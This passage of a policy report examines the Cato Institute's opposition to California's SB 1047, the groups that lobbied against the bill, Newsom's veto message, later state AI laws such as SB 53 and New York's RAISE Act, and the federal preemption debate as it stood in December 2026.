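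The two laws are a test of Huddleston's predictions. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) find "overwhelming convergence" between them, with small but meaningful differences, in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. This counts against the fear of contradictory state rules, at least for the largest models. It fits the Sacramento Effect fairly well, although here California influenced another legislature as well as companies.

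Cato does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The late-2025 post on preemption came out after Newsom had signed SB 53, but does not mention it and uses Colorado as its example of model regulation. The published description of *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash*, a Cato podcast from 12 March 2026 with Huddleston as the guest, lists a New York proposal on chatbot advice, the federal government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and public fears about AI, but not the RAISE Act. Cato's general case for preemption would cover both laws, but it does not show what Cato's scholars think of the laws' actual requirements.

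There is also no good evidence yet that SB 53 has imposed the costs Huddleston predicted for SB 1047. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that the reports SB 53 requires could expose trade secrets and be a heavy burden. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reported that Anthropic supported the law and said it would formalize what AI companies, including Anthropic, already did. Both claims are predictions, and Anthropic is one of the large companies best able to afford compliance. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law because it focuses on disclosure and leaves room for experiment.

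Nobody seems to have published measurements of SB 53's compliance costs, or shown that the law made a developer delay or cancel a model. Even if those costs prove small, Huddleston could fairly reply that SB 1047 would have required much more, including annual outside audits and a duty of reasonable care.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI regulation. The most developed bipartisan attempt is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing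 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft, known as the Great American AI Act, would have replaced state rules with a similar national standard for companies, much of which would have come from California. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the draft's transparency and incident-reporting requirements to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also have created a system of independent audits.

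Cato's writers kept asking for federal preemption. In October, responding to Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework, Londono (2026) insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any such law "must be a unifying, preemptive statute". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. In early December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreeing about preemption.

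The November midterm elections have made preemption a riskier goal for Cato. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, acknowledges that members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" regulation, and hopes the threat of a presidential veto will push them towards a lighter law. If Congress passes a strict national rule instead, companies will not be able to escape it by moving to another state.

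## Where did Cato stand among libertarian opponents, and did it affect the veto?

Cato's scholars opposed SB 1047, but they did little of the campaigning against it. Other free-market groups signed joint letters, criticized the bill clause by clause and lobbied the governor.

### The June coalition letter

In June 2024, ten people wrote to Wiener and the legislature, asking them to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The International Center for Law & Economics hosts the letter, and its director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, was one of the signatories. The others included Adam Thierer of R Street, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. They made four objections:

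1. Developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models.
2. Compliance costs and fees for the Frontier Model Division could drive companies out of California, at a time when the state had a budget deficit and relied on capital gains taxes.
3. The $100 million threshold was hard to measure, would encourage the new agency to search companies' accounts, and would penalize companies for investing.
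4. Precaution combined with liability would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

The first objection was overstated, because the "limited duty exemption" it concerned was optional and, after the June amendments, did not require certainty. The legislature later removed both the exemption and the Frontier Model Division.

The third objection still applied to much of the final text. Suppose one lab pays $120 million for a training run just over 10^26 operations, and computing prices then fall by a quarter. A rival can do the same run for $90 million and fall outside the bill, while the first lab must keep hiring auditors even though its model is no more powerful. The bill would then favour the company that spent less, whereas Huddleston feared it would favour the largest companies.

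No Cato scholar signed the letter, and Cato does not appear to have published a policy on joint letters. Its *Financial Information, Funding, and Independence* describes policies that let its scholars work "without outside influence", but this does not explain why none signed. Inserra's paper carries a notice that it is not an attempt to help or hinder any bill before Congress, but that does not explain it either, since SB 1047 was before a state legislature.

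Cato's authors certainly knew the signatories' work. Ten of the 42 notes in Inserra's paper cite Thierer, including the note for "permissionless innovation". Huddleston's article in Reason also relies on Thierer for its examples of other California proposals, such as a ban on self-checkout in shops.

### Who supplied legal detail, lobbying and commentary?

Dean Ball supplied much of the early legal detail, although he pointed out that he was not a lawyer. He published his critique in Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill. Ball noticed that the performance test could cover startups, because small teams kept building models that matched much larger, older ones. He also objected that developers would have to judge a model's dangers before training it and follow safety guidance from several bodies, some of which might conflict.

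In his best-known example, Ball had GPT-4 write an email in which a wastewater plant's IT director asks employees to reset their passwords. The text is innocent, but a hacker could add a malicious link and use it to break in. Ball asked how a developer could "reasonably exclude" that kind of misuse.

The example of the hacker's email is weaker than it looks, because the February text, which Ball quotes, counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A hacker can get a well-written email in many other ways. Ball also wrote that anyone who wrongly certified a model as safe would be guilty of a felony, but perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. His criticism of the performance test was sounder, and the legislature dropped that test in June.

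The R Street Institute wrote about the bill and lobbied against it. Its article *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, written before the August amendments, mainly criticized the new agency, its fees and the perjury clause. The article also claims that the agency could shut models down at its own discretion, a power the bill did not give it.

After the bill passed, R Street joined technology groups in a letter urging Newsom to veto it. R Street's Steven Greenhut quoted the letter in a Reason column, *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. The groups called the bill's critical harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. The American Spectator's *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen* quotes another passage, in which the groups called the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". That damage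 was also a prediction, since the bill was not yet law. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause such harms and that large models could make it easier.

Greenhut names only R Street among the groups that signed, so his column does not show whether Cato signed too. There is no public sign that Cato lobbied Newsom.

*Reason* published commentary from several sources, including Huddleston's article and Greenhut's column. Its August article, *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, covers issues that Cato's scholars did not address. It objects that the bill did not specify which safeguards would protect a developer from liability for derivatives, and it cites a 30 July Commerce Department report that advised against immediate restrictions on open model weights. But the article describes a version of the bill with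 a perjury clause and audits starting in 2028, both of which the legislature changed in August.

Other think tanks also criticized the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Levine later worked, published *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* on 29 May 2024, nine days before Huddleston's article appeared. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, put SB 1047 in the context of 31 AI bills then before the legislature. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the institute, argued that the danger was highly contested, and that if the models really were dangerous, the federal government should regulate them instead of California.

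Huddleston's article was closest in kind to Greenhut's column: a short argument for general readers, with little about the bill's provisions.

### Companies, investors and Democrats

The best-known opponents were technology companies, investors and researchers, not libertarian organisations. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* also lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the researchers Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, who worried about the effect on open models.

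These opponents sometimes reached Cato's conclusions for different reasons. OpenAI and Huddleston both wanted Congress to handle the matter, OpenAI because many of the harms concerned national security and Huddleston because one state's voters should not set policy for the whole country. OpenAI also had a direct interest, since the bill would probably have regulated it.

The technology trade group Chamber of Progress argued that computer code is protected speech and that the bill would unconstitutionally restrain it in advance. Inserra, who covers free expression for Cato, does not apply this argument to SB 1047 in his July paper on AI and speech. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* includes R Street and the coalition letter in its list of opponents, but not Cato. The page also repeats Ball's wastewater example at length.

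Several California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that developers cannot completely control what users do with their products, and that trying to certify certain outcomes could undermine users' privacy. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi warned that the bill would stifle innovation. Someone can hold all these views without accepting Cato's general case against precautionary regulation.

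### Newsom's veto message beside Cato's arguments

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that overlap with Cato's arguments in some places and contradict them in others.

| Newsom's position | Cato authors' position | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill might curtail innovation that benefits the public | Huddleston predicted that compliance costs would deter innovation | Yes |
| Rules should consider where and how people use a system, not just its size | Huddleston would pursue the person who misuses AI; Inserra favours a "risk-based" approach | Partly |
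| Rules need empirical evidence | Inserra wants "clear proof" of a risk of harm before precautionary rules | Partly |
| Smaller models may be just as dangerous, so the bill could create false security | Inserra would presume most AI applications innocent | No |
| California cannot wait for a major catastrophe, and developers must adopt safety protocols | Huddleston and Inserra oppose precaution as the default | No |
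| California may need to act alone if Congress does not | Huddleston and Inserra want federal law to override many state rules | No |

Newsom and Huddleston agreed only partly about use, because Newsom wanted new rules for risky uses, whereas Huddleston would first ask whether existing law already covered them. By his own count, Newsom had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days.

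His objection to regulating by size also has a weakness. A state can regulate how a hospital or an employer uses AI, but someone using AI to build a biological weapon will not report it to a regulator. In that case, the developer may be the only party a law can reach before the harm occurs.

Newsom's warning about false security is further from Cato's position than it first appears. If small models are equally dangerous, the natural remedy is a law that covers more models, whereas Huddleston objected to the cost of regulating even the large ones. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough, and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend it.

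Newsom asked for an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which sounds like a lower standard of evidence than Inserra's "clear proof".

Newsom also answered Rinehart's two-part argument without naming him. He disagreed with those who said there was "no problem here to solve" and with those who said California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as filling a void left by Congress.

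In his reaction for the R Street Institute, published the day after the veto, Thierer quotes the message selectively. He praises Newsom for rejecting a bill that could curtail innovation, but leaves out the first half of the sentence he is quoting, where Newsom warns that smaller models may be equally dangerous. Thierer's main principle, that regulators should address what AI systems do instead of limiting their underlying capabilities, is close to Newsom's complaint about size, and closer than anything Cato's scholars wrote about the bill.

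### Cato's response to the veto

Cato does not appear to have published a response in the days after the veto. Its magazine *Regulation* covered the decision that winter, and Levine's 2025 paper for Cato mentions the bill only in passing.

Other opponents responded within hours or days. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Daniel Castro, who had signed the coalition letter, called the veto "the right decision for California's digital economy" but rejected Newsom's suggestion that California might act alone. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* called the veto a small victory in a larger war against a patchwork of state laws, and recommended R Street's commentary.

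### Did Cato influence the decision?

Most accounts credit the technology industry with the veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames an industry pressure campaign, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the industry's money and power. Both supported the bill, so they had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that Newsom found the objections persuasive. But business figures on the other side, quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), also pointed to opposition from local industry, and a political scientist interviewed by KQED credited industry voices.

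*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), a more neutral account, summarizes the opponents' arguments without crediting any particular organisation. No account of the veto appears to credit Cato.

Newsom's choice of advisers also suggests whom he listened to. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that Li, who had publicly opposed it, would help lead a group working on new guardrails for AI. He did not need Cato to warn him that SB 1047 might hurt innovation, because Californian companies, researchers and members of his own party were already doing so.

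The veto message is also evidence against a direct influence. Huddleston's most distinctive argument was that California should not set AI policy for the country, and Newsom rejected it. Many other opponents shared the views on which Newsom and Cato agreed, so the overlap cannot show whose argument persuaded him.

Letters or meeting records from the governor's office might still show contact with Cato, or a former aide might recall using its work. Cato could also have influenced the veto indirectly by supplying arguments that other opponents passed on, but then some of them would probably have cited Huddleston or used her phrase "Sacramento Effect". The coalition letter, the Chamber of Progress page and Thierer's post do neither, though Thierer makes much the same complaint about California regulating companies in other states.
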